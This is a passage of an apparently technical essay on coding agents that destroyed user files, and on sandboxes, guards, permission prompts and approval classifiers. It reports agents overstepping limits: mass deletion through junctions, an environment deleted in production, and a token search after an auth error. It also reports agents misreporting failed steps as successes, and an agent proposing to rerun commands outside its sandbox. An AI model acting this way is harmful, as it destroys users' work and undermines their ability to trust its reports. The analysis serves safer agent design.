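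The no-overwrite option, `mv -n`, needs no list. With it, mv either moves a file to a free name or leaves it where it was, so the number of files never falls. By induction, that holds for a loop of any length and for any function f, even a nonsensical one. Had the agent used it, one picture would have had a wrong name and 882 would have kept their old ones. The guarantee assumes that no other program creates a file with the target name between mv's check and its move. (Gemini CLI lost its user's files through a similar series of overwrites, but after a failed step that it took for a success.)

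An agent can leave out "-n". A scaffold could provide a rename tool that takes a list of old and new names, checks it and never overwrites a file, and an engineer could easily prove the tool correct. But the agent could still rename the files with a shell loop, so the proof would protect the pictures only if the shell couldn't change them.

### 614 doors out of a mirror

In September 2026, a developer on Windows asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror, a second copy of a project that the developer used for testing. The existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like folders but lead to other folders elsewhere on the disk. A safe script removes a junction without touching the folder it leads to, but the agent's script followed the junctions and deleted the files in those folders.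 The fullest account is *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026).

The script finished in 103 seconds. Its log listed 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the mirror. The developer believed the other 48,218 were live project files. The script also damaged the .git folder, which stores the project's past versions, and the developer admitted having no current copy on a remote host. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* adds that the project analysed historical stock-options data and that its file history was unrecoverable.

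All of this comes from one Reddit post, which the developer or the site has since deleted, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes. Antipov found no independent confirmation of the scale. The mechanism is believable, however, because mistaking a link for a real folder is common enough to have its own entry in the standard list of software weaknesses. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44470* (2026) records a security flaw of that type in Anthropic's Claude Desktop for Windows.

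Consider how a guard might have protected the live files. Suppose the mirror is in `C:\work\mirror`, the live project is in `C:\work\live`, and the rule is that the agent may delete only inside the mirror. The mirror's "data" folder is a junction to the live project's "data" folder. The script tries to delete

p = `C:\work\mirror\data\prices.csv`.

A simple guard permits any path that begins with `C:\work\mirror\`. This path does, so the guard permits the command, and Windows follows the junction out of the mirror and deletes the live price file. An engineer could have correctly proved beforehand that the guard permits only paths with that beginning. But relying on the guard to protect the live file also requires assuming that every such path leads to a file in the mirror, and one junction makes that assumption false.

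**Checking the location.** When it checks a deletion, a better guard gets the path's actual location from Windows and permits the deletion only if that location is inside the mirror. Here the location is `C:\work\live\data\prices.csv`, which is outside the mirror, so the guard blocks the deletion. Checking every deletion this way would have prevented the loss.

It can still fail if the disk changes. The rule is about r₂(p), the location at the moment of deletion, and to get from the check to the rule a proof has to assume that

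r₁(p) = r₂(p).

A folder can change between the guard's check and the deletion. Suppose the guard sees that "data" is an ordinary folder and approves deleting it. If a backup or build program then replaces the folder with a junction to the live project to save space, the deletion affects the live project. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. It is usually discussed as something an attacker exploits, but two agents working in one project could cause it by accident. The remedy is to open the folder once, check what was opened, and delete through the same open handle, so that a later change to the name has no effect.

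Claude Code resolves links for some commands. According to Anthropic, in the mode that accepts file edits without asking, a write is not approved automatically if its path resolves outside the working folder. But such a check needs a path to examine. In September the agent ran a script that deleted 55,550 paths, and the command that starts such a script need not contain any of them. The guard would have had to analyze the script itself to determine what it would do.

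### Why no program can check every script

No checking program can correctly decide for every program whether that program will delete a protected file. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, if the final contents of the disk count as the program's output. The theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others don't, as long as the property concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks.

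The argument for this case is short. Suppose somebody had a checker that reads any script and always answers correctly whether it would delete the protected file F. Take any calculation q that doesn't touch files, and write the script

*run q, then delete F.*

No program can tell, for every script, whether running it will delete a given file. A script that runs a calculation and then deletes a file will delete it only if the calculation finishes. A checker that could always predict the deletion could therefore tell whether any calculation finishes. That would solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can. The same limit applies to language models, including the classifier that reviews commands in Claude Code's auto mode, because they are programs too.

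The theorem is about idealised computers with unlimited memory and time. A real scaffold could stop every script after ten minutes, so a checker could in principle simulate the full ten minutes on a copy of the disk. But that amounts to running the script somewhere harmless first, and the copy would have to match the real disk, including its junctions.

The theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is always right, but a guard can still refuse any script it can't show to be harmless. Such a guard would block some good scripts, which would be a serious drawback for an agent that writes new scripts all day.

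A competent programmer could probably have found the fault in each of these commands within minutes, given the shell and the state of the disk, so it would be wrong to blame the accidents on Rice's theorem. The theorem does explain why adding another forbidden pattern after each accident never makes the list complete. The patterns will always misjudge some script, and some of the misjudged scripts may not look like scripts. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Windows user who asked Codex on 4 August 2026 to audit the files of earlier sessions. One of those files contained Codex's own safety instructions, which included a destructive command. Bash read part of the file as code and deleted the user's home folder.

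### Letting the operating system refuse

The operating system doesn't have to predict what a script will do. Whatever language a script is written in, it has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, each time it wants to delete, rename or change a file. The kernel can refuse. If W is the set of files that an agent's commands may change, the guarantee is simply

M ⊨ (A ⇒ every file that the agent's commands change is in W).

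The kernel applies the limit to the file a path resolves to at the moment of the request, so it handles junctions and leaves no gap between check and deletion. The limit would also hold despite the quotation error. If "rmdir" started at the root of C:, the kernel would block each deletion until the command reached something in W.

The limit has to cover programs that the command starts, or an agent could escape it by running a script. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* states that Claude Code's sandbox covers scripts and subprocesses for this reason. Both macOS and Linux have ready-made tools for such limits. Windows had nothing that suited a coding agent, so OpenAI built its own sandbox, as Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. One existing Windows tool works only for applications whose file needs are known in advance. Another provides a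 disposable desktop that is cut off from the user's real project, and it isn't available on the Home edition.

OpenAI's solution creates an artificial identity called "sandbox-write" and gives it permission to write in the working folder and any others the user has configured. Codex then starts each command under a token that makes Windows check every write twice. The account running the command must have permission, and so must at least one identity on a list that includes "sandbox-write". For a file in Program Files, the second check should fail. But the list also includes "Everyone", so the agent can still write to any folder that the machine's owner has opened to all users.

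This kind of confinement would probably have saved the Mac user's photos, most of Wolak's files and both Cursor users' drives. Cursor's staff told Aleksey_Nm that the Cursor terminal has no sandbox on Windows. Claude Code had a sandbox for Macs and Linux in late 2025, but no account of the home-folder cases mentions anyone turning it on.

### What confinement still assumes

A small set of trusted components replaces the unpredictable script, but A doesn't become empty. For Claude Code, Anthropic's documentation shows that a proof would need at least these assumptions:

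- **The sandbox is running.** It is off by default and doesn't exist for Windows itself. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. A setting called failIfUnavailable makes it exit instead.
- **Nothing else changes files.** The sandbox covers shell commands. Claude's own editing tools, and outside tools connected to it, run outside the sandbox under other rules.
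- **Commands can't leave.** When a command fails in the sandbox, the model may ask to run it again without the sandbox. Depending on the settings, the user, a classifier or nobody reviews that request. A user who earlier approved all commands of the same form has approved the unconfined retry too. The user can turn retries off.
- **W is what the user thinks it is.** By default it includes the folder in which the user started the agent. Someone who starts it in the home folder has permitted changes to the whole home folder.
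- **The operating system enforces its own limits correctly.**

Users can set the first three. Few people have reason to doubt the last, but one report casts some doubt on it. In the thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user writes that the Documents folder on a friend's Mac lost all its contents on 22 September 2026, the day they first used Codex. The user says the session log shows a sandbox limited to the subfolder Documents/Codex. If that is right, either the sandbox failed or something outside it deleted the files. A file-syncing fault would look much the same. Nobody has established the cause.

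### Files inside the permitted folder

An agent can't do much work on a project without changing its files, so W has to include them. Confinement therefore doesn't protect the files the user is currently working on. The 883 pictures were in the folder the user had asked the agent to change, and any sandbox that allowed the rename would also have allowed the overwriting.

Whether a sandbox would have prevented the damage in the junction case depends on which folders the developer made writable. If only the mirror had been writable, the kernel would have blocked all 48,218 deletions in the live project. But the developer was using Claude Code to repair that project, so its folder was very likely the working folder, and an ordinary sandbox would have allowed them all. Codex's Windows sandbox would have protected the .git folder, which it makes read-only even inside the working folder. The developer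 could then have restored everything saved in git, but not newer work.

In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a Codex user describes the same nested command, this time meant to delete a small test folder. Almost everything in the project folder disappeared, though the rest of the drive survived. The user suspects that the command ended up targeting the whole project folder. The target may instead have been the root of the drive, as in the Cursor cases, and the sandbox may have blocked every deletion outside the project. If so, the sandbox worked as designed and the user still lost the project. This is a guess, because the user doesn't say whether the sandbox was on.

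Docker argues that losing the workspace is tolerable because a developer can reproduce it "from the source repo", but this holds only for work already saved elsewhere. The developer with the junctions could not reproduce the lost work this way, and neither could anyone with an afternoon of unsaved changes.

The kernel also can't distinguish important files from unimportant ones in a permitted folder. Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, in January 2026. Shortly afterward, the investor Nick Davidov asked it to tidy his wife's desktop and permitted it to delete only temporary Office files. According to Docker, the agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. It used terminal commands, so the photos never went to the Mac's Trash. Davidov recovered them from iCloud, which keeps deleted files for 30 days.

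## Failed steps that agents treated as successes

Agents usually need several commands to finish a job, and each step relies on the result of the one before. For example, an agent might create a folder and then move files into it, or search for a function and write it if it's missing. If the agent is wrong about a result, its next command can do damage even if it would otherwise have been fine.

### Gupta's missing folder

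In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, was comparing Google's Gemini CLI with Claude Code on a Windows computer. He calls himself a curious product manager, not a developer, and he had kept his experiments in a separate test folder. He asked Gemini CLI to rename that folder and move its files to "anuraag_xyz project".

The agent couldn't rename the folder it was running in. It proposed making a new folder on the desktop and moving the files there. It ran mkdir, the command that creates a folder, and then this:

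`move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

The two dots stand for the folder one level up, here the desktop. In the Hacker News discussion, which frontpage reproduces, a reader who went through the session points out that "move *" moves files but not subfolders. The agent then moved the subfolders separately.

Gupta found no new folder on his desktop, and the old one was empty. When he asked for the files back, the agent repeatedly tried to move them out of the nonexistent folder, according to LatestLY. It finally wrote that mkdir had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the moves as successful. Google had not commented when Mashable published its story, which is quoted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*.

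### Whether the files overwrote each other

According to Gupta, the folder did not exist, so the move command renamed each file "anuraag_xyz project" and each one overwrote the last, much as the 883 pictures did on the Mac. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) repeats this explanation as fact, but Gupta wrote that he had almost no knowledge of the Windows command line and that AI had helped him with the analysis.

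His analysis cites Microsoft's documentation of move as evidence for the renaming, but that page doesn't mention missing folders. According to the command's help text, which CodeProject reproduces, users can give a new file name only when moving a single file. One critic on Hacker News reports that with several files the command stops with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file", but another insists that it creates the missing folder. According to Microsoft, move asks before overwriting a file unless it runs in a batch script, a file of stored commands. Microsoft's page doesn't mention commands that another program passes to the shell.

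PowerShell handles a missing destination folder differently. According to Microsoft's *Move-Item*, the first file takes the folder's name, and the command then reports an error because that name exists. The remaining files would have stayed where they were, but Gupta's did not. PowerShell probably didn't run his commands anyway. The AI Incident Database links to a "full powershell conversation", but an early July 2025 version of Gemini CLI's *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)* states that the tool passes commands to cmd on Windows. Gupta had presumably started Gemini CLI from a PowerShell window.

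The agent could still have overwritten the files if it moved them one at a time and wasn't prompted to confirm. But that should have left one file called "anuraag_xyz project" on the desktop, and the reader who went through the session found no such file in the output. The press accounts describe a surviving file, but this seems to be a deduction from Gupta's theory rather than something he found.

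The files may also have survived in the wrong place. Gemini CLI runs on Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript programs. *Fix "filename, directory name, or volume label syntax is incorrect"* (2026), a repair that GitHub's Copilot wrote for an unrelated program, describes how Node.js writes inner quotation marks as \" when it passes a command to cmd. Cmd doesn't follow that convention, and the same kind of disagreement probably sent Cursor's rmdir to the root of the drive. If it happened here, cmd read the target as

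`\..\anuraag_xyz project`

That path starts at the root of the drive, which has no parent, so the two dots have no effect. Mkdir would then have created the folder at the root without an error, and move would have put the files there. This is a guess, but it fits the empty folder, the bare desktop and the lack of an obvious error better than overwriting does. LatestLY reports that Gupta searched the desktop and double-checked the path, but doesn't mention the root of the drive.

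### The gap between mkdir and move

Let D be the folder that Gupta wanted on his desktop, and let s be the exit status of mkdir. An exit status is a number that a program returns when it ends, and by convention 0 means success. For a file f, the two steps are:

{the desktop exists} mkdir D {s = 0 ⇒ D is a folder}

{D is a folder and contains nothing named f} move f D {D contains f, unchanged}

Both assumptions about tool semantics are reasonable, but the second requires D to be a folder, and the first guarantees that only when s is 0. If the quotation marks changed the path, the first assumption was false, because mkdir returned 0 after creating a different folder. Either way, the model proceeded as if D existed, and no software checked that it did before the moves ran.

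Let φ be the rule that the scaffold never runs a move into a folder that doesn't exist. In Gupta's session this rule was delegated. A guard could enforce it by asking the operating system, immediately before each move, whether D is a folder, and refusing the move if it isn't. This check would replace the model's belief, and a proof of φ would assume that:

- every move passes through the guard;
- the operating system's answer is true when the guard receives it;
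- nothing removes or replaces D before the move runs;
- the check and the move refer to the same folder.

The last assumption could fail if the guard checked for the folder by sending another command through cmd. The misread quotation marks could direct that check to the top of the drive too, where the guard would find a folder and allow the moves. A guard that used the scaffold's own file functions would check the desktop, find no folder and leave Gupta's files in place. This guard would work whichever explanation of the loss is right, so an engineer can choose it without settling the dispute.

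A simpler safeguard is to end the destination with a backslash. One commenter showed that `move 1 ..\1\` fails with "The system cannot find the path specified" when the folder is missing, and moves nothing. The command then checks for the folder as part of the move, leaving no gap between the two. But the path still goes through cmd, so this wouldn't help if cmd misread it.

According to WinBuzzer, Gupta complained that the agent never made a read-after-write check, which means reading something back after changing it. When files are being moved, this check is most useful after the scaffold copies them and before it deletes the originals. The scaffold reads the copies back and compares them with the originals before deleting the originals.

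The order of copying, checking and deleting matters. Suppose the scaffold copied, checked and deleted one file at a time while every copy went to the same name. Each copy would be intact when checked, but the next one would overwrite it, so every check would pass and all but the last file would be lost. If the scaffold instead makes all the copies and compares them with the originals before deleting anything, only the last one matches, and it can stop with every original still in place. This needs enough disk space for a second copy of everything, which is a small amount for a folder of experiments but may not be for a film archive.

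### What an exit status leaves out

According to Gemini CLI's documentation, its shell tool returns the command's output, any error messages and the exit code to the model, among other things. The documentation recommends using the errors and the code to judge whether the command worked. The press accounts don't give mkdir's exit code. If it wasn't 0, the model had the warning in its prompt and didn't act on it, and a scaffold that stopped after any nonzero code would have saved the files. Gupta's analysis suggested that mkdir's many error codes had confused the agent. A commenter replied that programmers normally just compare the code with 0, which ordinary software can do without a model.

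If the exit code was 0, that check would have passed. An exit code of 0 means only that the program reported no error, and an agent can write a command that hides even a reported error. In the forum thread *Cursor fails to use mv* (2026), an agent joined one mkdir, nine moves and the removal of a folder with "&&", which runs each command only if the previous one succeeded. This was sensible because the second move reused a file name that the first had freed. But the agent ended the line with "|| true", which makes the whole line return 0 even if a command in it fails. If the fifth move had failed, the shell would have skipped the remaining four and still returned 0.

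The shell crashed in Cursor's sandbox before moving anything. The agent read the error message and proposed running the line again outside the sandbox.

A Mac user in the same thread describes a more worrying fault, in which Cursor showed failed commands as successful. Cursor was running the agent's commands automatically in the sandbox, and all of them failed. Cursor used to ask for permission when a command couldn't run, but now, the user writes, "it will show success". The command in the user's example was meant to check whether two releases of a program existed, but it returned only shell errors. Cursor's staff confirmed that these errors came from a known sandbox bug. They didn't comment on the success label, and it isn't clear whether the model received that label or only the user saw it. If the model received it, it could have concluded that neither release existed.

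RayC (2026), in *Agent Shell tool silently no-ops*, reports that in a Windows folder whose path contained "#", every command from Cursor's agent returned exit code 0 and empty output after about 40 milliseconds, but nothing had run. The same commands worked when RayC typed them into Cursor's terminal. The logs, which are detailed, recorded Cursor's approval of each command but no shell starting afterwards. A staff member couldn't reproduce the fault in several folders with "#" in their paths, so the character may not be the cause.

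A successful mkdir also returns 0 and prints nothing, so an agent working in RayC's folder could not have told from that result that the new folder was missing. RayC exposed the fault by running `echo test`, which should have printed "test" but printed nothing. A scaffold could run the same test with a random word at the start of each session and stop if the shell didn't print the word. This would catch a shell that never runs anything, but not one that fails only on certain commands.

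### When the guard receives a false observation

In *grep_search returns false 0 results with absolute file paths*, a Windows user on Google's developer forum reports that a search tool in Google's coding agent returns zero matches whenever the agent gives it a file's full path, even when the file contains the text. The agent uses full paths by default, so it concludes that a function doesn't exist and starts damaging working code. The user doesn't include a session log, so the damage is harder to judge than the fault.

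Suppose a scaffold has a guard that lets the agent add a function only if the project has none with that name. Let n be the number of matches the tool returns and N the number actually in the project. An engineer can prove that the guard permits the addition only when n = 0. But the rule is about N, so the proof also needs the assumption

n = 0 ⇒ N = 0.

The search tool made this false. The guard worked as proved, so verifying it further would not have found the mistake, which was in the number it received. A proof attempt can still help if the engineer treats tool results, like the model's proposals, as inputs that can take any value. The model checker then returns the counterexample n = 0, N = 1, and someone has to fix the search or document that the guard depends on it.

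Part of the problem is that a result of zero can mean either that the text isn't there or that the search failed. The standard Unix program grep distinguishes the two by exit status, with 1 for no match and 2 for an error. A guard could then treat only status 1 as evidence that a function is missing, provided the tool detects its own failure. The forum user's fix was to give the tool a folder and name the file in a separate field, and to put an instruction to do this in GEMINI.md, a text file that the model reads. This may well work, but it relies on the model to follow the instruction.

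An agent can also get a result that is true inside its sandbox but false outside it. Another Mac user in the Cursor thread had an agent that couldn't compile a Rust program it had compiled one turn earlier. The command that lists installed versions of the Rust compiler listed none, because the sandbox had directed it to a temporary folder. The Mac itself presumably still had the compiler. Such a result is dangerous when the agent's next step changes something outside the sandbox.

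### A second reading of the same state

If two readings are each wrong once in 100 times and fail independently, both are wrong together once in 10,000 times. If they always fail for the same reason, both are wrong together once in 100 times, and the second reading adds nothing. The value of a second reading therefore depends on how often it is wrong when the first one is.

Repeating the faulty search with the same path would return zero again, but opening the file and looking for the function would probably reveal it. In RayC's folder, listing the files after a mkdir would have returned another 0 and another blank, because the listing would have used the same broken tool. The terminal offered a separate way to check.

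Suppose a guard requires two readings before it acts. Let B₁ be the assumption that the first reading can be trusted, and B₂ the same assumption about the second. As with the conditions at PocketOS, the proof then needs only B₁ ∨ B₂, so only one reading has to be right. This helps if different faults would be needed to make each reading wrong. If a single fault in a sandbox can make both assumptions false, the proof is still valid, but the second reading adds little protection.

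One commenter on Gupta's loss asked whether a second language model should check the first one's output. A second model might notice an error message that the first overlooked. But if it reads only the same transcript, it can't discover a missing folder that the transcript doesn't mention.

The second reading also has to come after the last change. In *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, _Z11 describes a session with Google's coding tool in which the agent reported a successful build. The build had run before the command that emptied the files, so it had tested code that no longer existed. Google's staff could not reproduce the loss. _Z11 asked for a check that builds happen after the final change to the source. A scaffold could enforce this by comparing the time of the build with the time of the last change.

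Agents can also mistake a possible step for an impossible one, as Replit's agent did with Lemkin's rollback.

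## Human approval as a safeguard

When a guard can't determine whether a command is safe, it can prompt the user for approval. But approval doesn't always prevent an accident, as Grigorev found when he let his agent run "terraform destroy". Its value as a safeguard depends on the person who gives it, and software can check very little about that person.

### What an approval has to establish

Let ψ be the rule that an agent destroys nothing unless someone entitled to give it up has knowingly agreed. A guard that asks before every destructive command upholds ψ only under four conditions:

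- C₁: the person saw this particular action.
- C₂: the person understood what it would do.
- C₃: the person had the authority to allow it.
- C₄: the action that ran was the one the person approved.

With A for the usual assumptions, including complete mediation, the guarantee is

M ⊨ (A ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ C₃ ∧ C₄ ⇒ ψ).

An approval needs all four, and each can fail while the others hold.

Human approval fails as a safeguard when one answer covers later actions that the user hasn't seen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a Codex approval prompt for changing one word in a file. One of the options is "don't ask again for sed -i", where `sed -i` is a command that edits files in place. A user who chooses that option may know the command well and own every file, but won't see the later edits before they happen.

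C₂ failed for Grigorev because he was wrong about what the command would delete. He knew which command would run, he had the authority to run it, and that same command ran.

C₄ could fail if a developer reads and approves a cleanup script, but a second agent working in the same folder changes the script before it runs. Metere uses the criterion that every observable side effect must correspond to exactly one action logged as approved and executed, which would expose some mismatches of this kind. The criterion doesn't help with the first three conditions, because careless and careful approvals leave the same log entry.

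*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how some products have users approve a whole plan instead of individual actions. People may understand a plan more easily than a shell command. But C₄ then requires the scaffold to determine whether each command belongs to the plan, which is much harder than comparing two pieces of text.

### The Kiro outage at AWS

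The problem in a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) was how much authority an AI coding agent had. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Amazon's own agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval, although AWS normally requires one.

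Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. It also argued that the same fault could have caused an outage if the engineer had used a different tool or worked without one.

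The newspaper reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool. Amazon called the claim that the second outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the outage had happened elsewhere in the company.

The two accounts of the December outage disagree more about what was to blame than about what happened. Amazon called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", which concedes that they were. Its blog post calls the interruption brief but doesn't give a duration or mention a deletion, so the only evidence for the 13-hour duration and the decision to delete the environment comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources. AWS wrote an internal postmortem, but it isn't public.

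Neither account makes clear whether Kiro asked for approval before it deleted anything. If the engineer had configured it not to ask, nobody approved the deletion. If it asked and the engineer agreed, one person approved a change that normally needs approval from two, so C₃ failed even if the engineer fully understood the request. One employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that it didn't ask.

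In the second case, AWS needed a rule that no production change runs until someone other than the operator has approved it, so a proof that Kiro never acts without its operator's approval would not have helped. The access controls have to enforce this rule, because they can refuse a request from any tool. A proof that the rule holds would then assume that every role has the permissions the policy intends, which was false by Amazon's own account.

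Amazon is right that an engineer could have caused the same outage by hand, though the engineer would first have had to think of deleting the environment. That possibility is one reason to require a second approver for people too.

Amazon afterwards introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", and The Decoder also mentions staff training. The peer review could mean that a colleague reviews each change to production, and so can see a deletion before it happens. It could also mean that the colleague only reviews whether an engineer should have access to production, in which case only the engineer sees the deletion, and C₁ fails for the reviewer.

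Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week of March 2026. Amazon said that only one involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer made the decision, but based it on false information from the agent, so C₂ failed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a promise of "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site, found in internal documents obtained by CNBC. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

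### How people answer permission prompts

Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's 2026 engineering note *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company later reported a figure of 97%. These rates are not proof that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

The same note describes accidents from Anthropic's internal log. Agents deleted remote git branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. After an authentication error, one agent searched through configuration files for other tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did. Another agent, told to "cancel my job", tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it might have belonged to someone else.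 Most of these actions would look routine to a person asked to approve them.

An experiment gives better evidence about how much attention people pay to permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an outside vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. At some point in each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. (Approving it ran nothing harmful.) Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

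Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the automated alternative that did better. The testers also risked nothing of their own, and people probably pay more attention when the files are theirs, so 13.6% may understate the rate in ordinary use. The drop over a session is harder to dismiss, although testers who saw more than 50 prompts may have differed from the others in other ways.

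Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

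These self-reports come from volunteers, not a representative sample. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

### Letting a model approve

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode takes over most of these decisions. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flagged.

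The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised the action, which is one of the four conditions. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server.

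In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it allowed (about 5%), compared with 13.6% overall. Having a tired person review the commands that auto mode's classifier allowed would therefore have added very little protection.

Auto mode also did better in real use, but this evidence is less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and a model graded the sessions.

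With a classifier, the rule is still delegated, but to a second model. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

### A true theorem about a click

An engineer can prove that a simple scaffold never runs a destructive command without the user's approval. The proof is much like the one for the refund rule. Nobody can predict the model's proposal or the user's answer, so the proof allows both to take any value. It therefore covers every possible user, including one who always clicks "yes".

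For that user, the guarded scaffold runs the same commands as a plain loop with no guard, so it can destroy anything the plain loop can while φ stays true. If the dangerous prompts in Anthropic's experiment had been real and the scaffold had come with this proof, φ would have held in all 1,053 sessions, including the 910 in which the tester approved the command.

The engineer must add the four conditions to get from φ to ψ. Software can establish C₄ by running exactly what it displayed, and can support C₃ by checking who is logged in and what that person may approve. C₁ and C₂ concern what a person noticed and understood. The engineer can add "the user reads and understands every prompt" to A, which makes the theorem look much stronger, but about six in seven of the testers approved a command they should have refused.

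The proof of φ still has a modest use. If a destructive command runs, the engineer knows that either somebody approved it or an assumption in A was false, so the fault isn't in the guard's code.

### Approving a command or approving its effects

Scaffolds can do more about C₂ by changing what the prompt shows. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user enough. The Codex prompt for changing one word displayed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the file afterwards, although the effect was one changed line. Short commands can be just as obscure. "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever is in that file.

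One remedy is YoloFS, a Linux file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent sees its edits and deletions as if they had happened, but the original files stay untouched. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed, and the agent can restore an earlier state. At the end, the user sees a list of files added, changed, deleted or renamed, and accepts or discards the changes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user for approval before it allows access to sensitive files.

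YoloFS runs the script and records what it did, which avoids the limit that Rice's theorem places on checking scripts in advance. This also helps with C₄, because YoloFS applies the same changes that the user reviewed. A proof therefore mainly has to assume that nothing alters the originals or the held-back copies between the review and the application.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command, such as a code formatter, secretly deleted or overwrote files. Claude Code avoided the damage in one task without YoloFS, and noticed and undid it in eight when using YoloFS. In the other three, it judged the changes to be normal, including a deployment script's deletion of the source folder, but the user could still have rejected them. No human users took part, so the study can't show how many people would have rejected the changes, and someone who approves 50 commands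 without reading them might do the same with a long list of files.

A summary could make such a list easier to judge. In the Windows junction accident, a preview that read "55,550 files to delete, 48,218 of them outside the mirror" would have been hard to approve by mistake.

Grigorev caught the first mistake, the duplicates, when he had Terraform's list of effects to look at, but missed the second when he had only a command and a plausible reason for it. This comparison is limited to one person's decisions on one evening.

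Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey. Developers who inspect diffs, which show the changed lines of code, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, though this may be because they are more careful people.

Previews also have limits. YoloFS covers files on one machine, so it could not have held back the request that deleted PocketOS's volume at Railway. Even an accurate preview can need interpretation, as with the column deletions that Replit asks users to approve when they publish. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether an action can be reversed, which may matter more to a hurried user than the exact command.

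### Whether fewer prompts protect more

Each approval prompt gives a person another chance to stop a mistake. The argument for fewer prompts, with more explanation in each, is that people who review many routine requests have less attention left for a dangerous one.

Suppose that a user who has to approve everything catches a share c₀ of the dangerous actions. A filter instead lets routine actions run and asks only about the rest, but it misses a share m of the dangerous ones. If the user catches a share c₁ of those that the filter passes on, fewer prompts protect more when

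(1 − m)c₁ > c₀.

Anthropic's 52 cases give a miss rate of m = 0.17, and testers' refusal rate after 50 prompts gives c₀ = 0.05. With these values, the filter helps if c₁ is above about 6%, and testers early in a session refused at a rate of about 17%. For a reviewer who catches 90% of dangerous actions, c₁ would have to exceed 108%, which is impossible. The filter would therefore help most tired users but harm an exceptionally careful one. Anthropic likewise calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

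Even in the favourable case, the user stops only about 14% of the dangerous actions, so asking less often is not enough.

The best evidence against the opposing view comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a controlled study of 113 people without software backgrounds. Each participant supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

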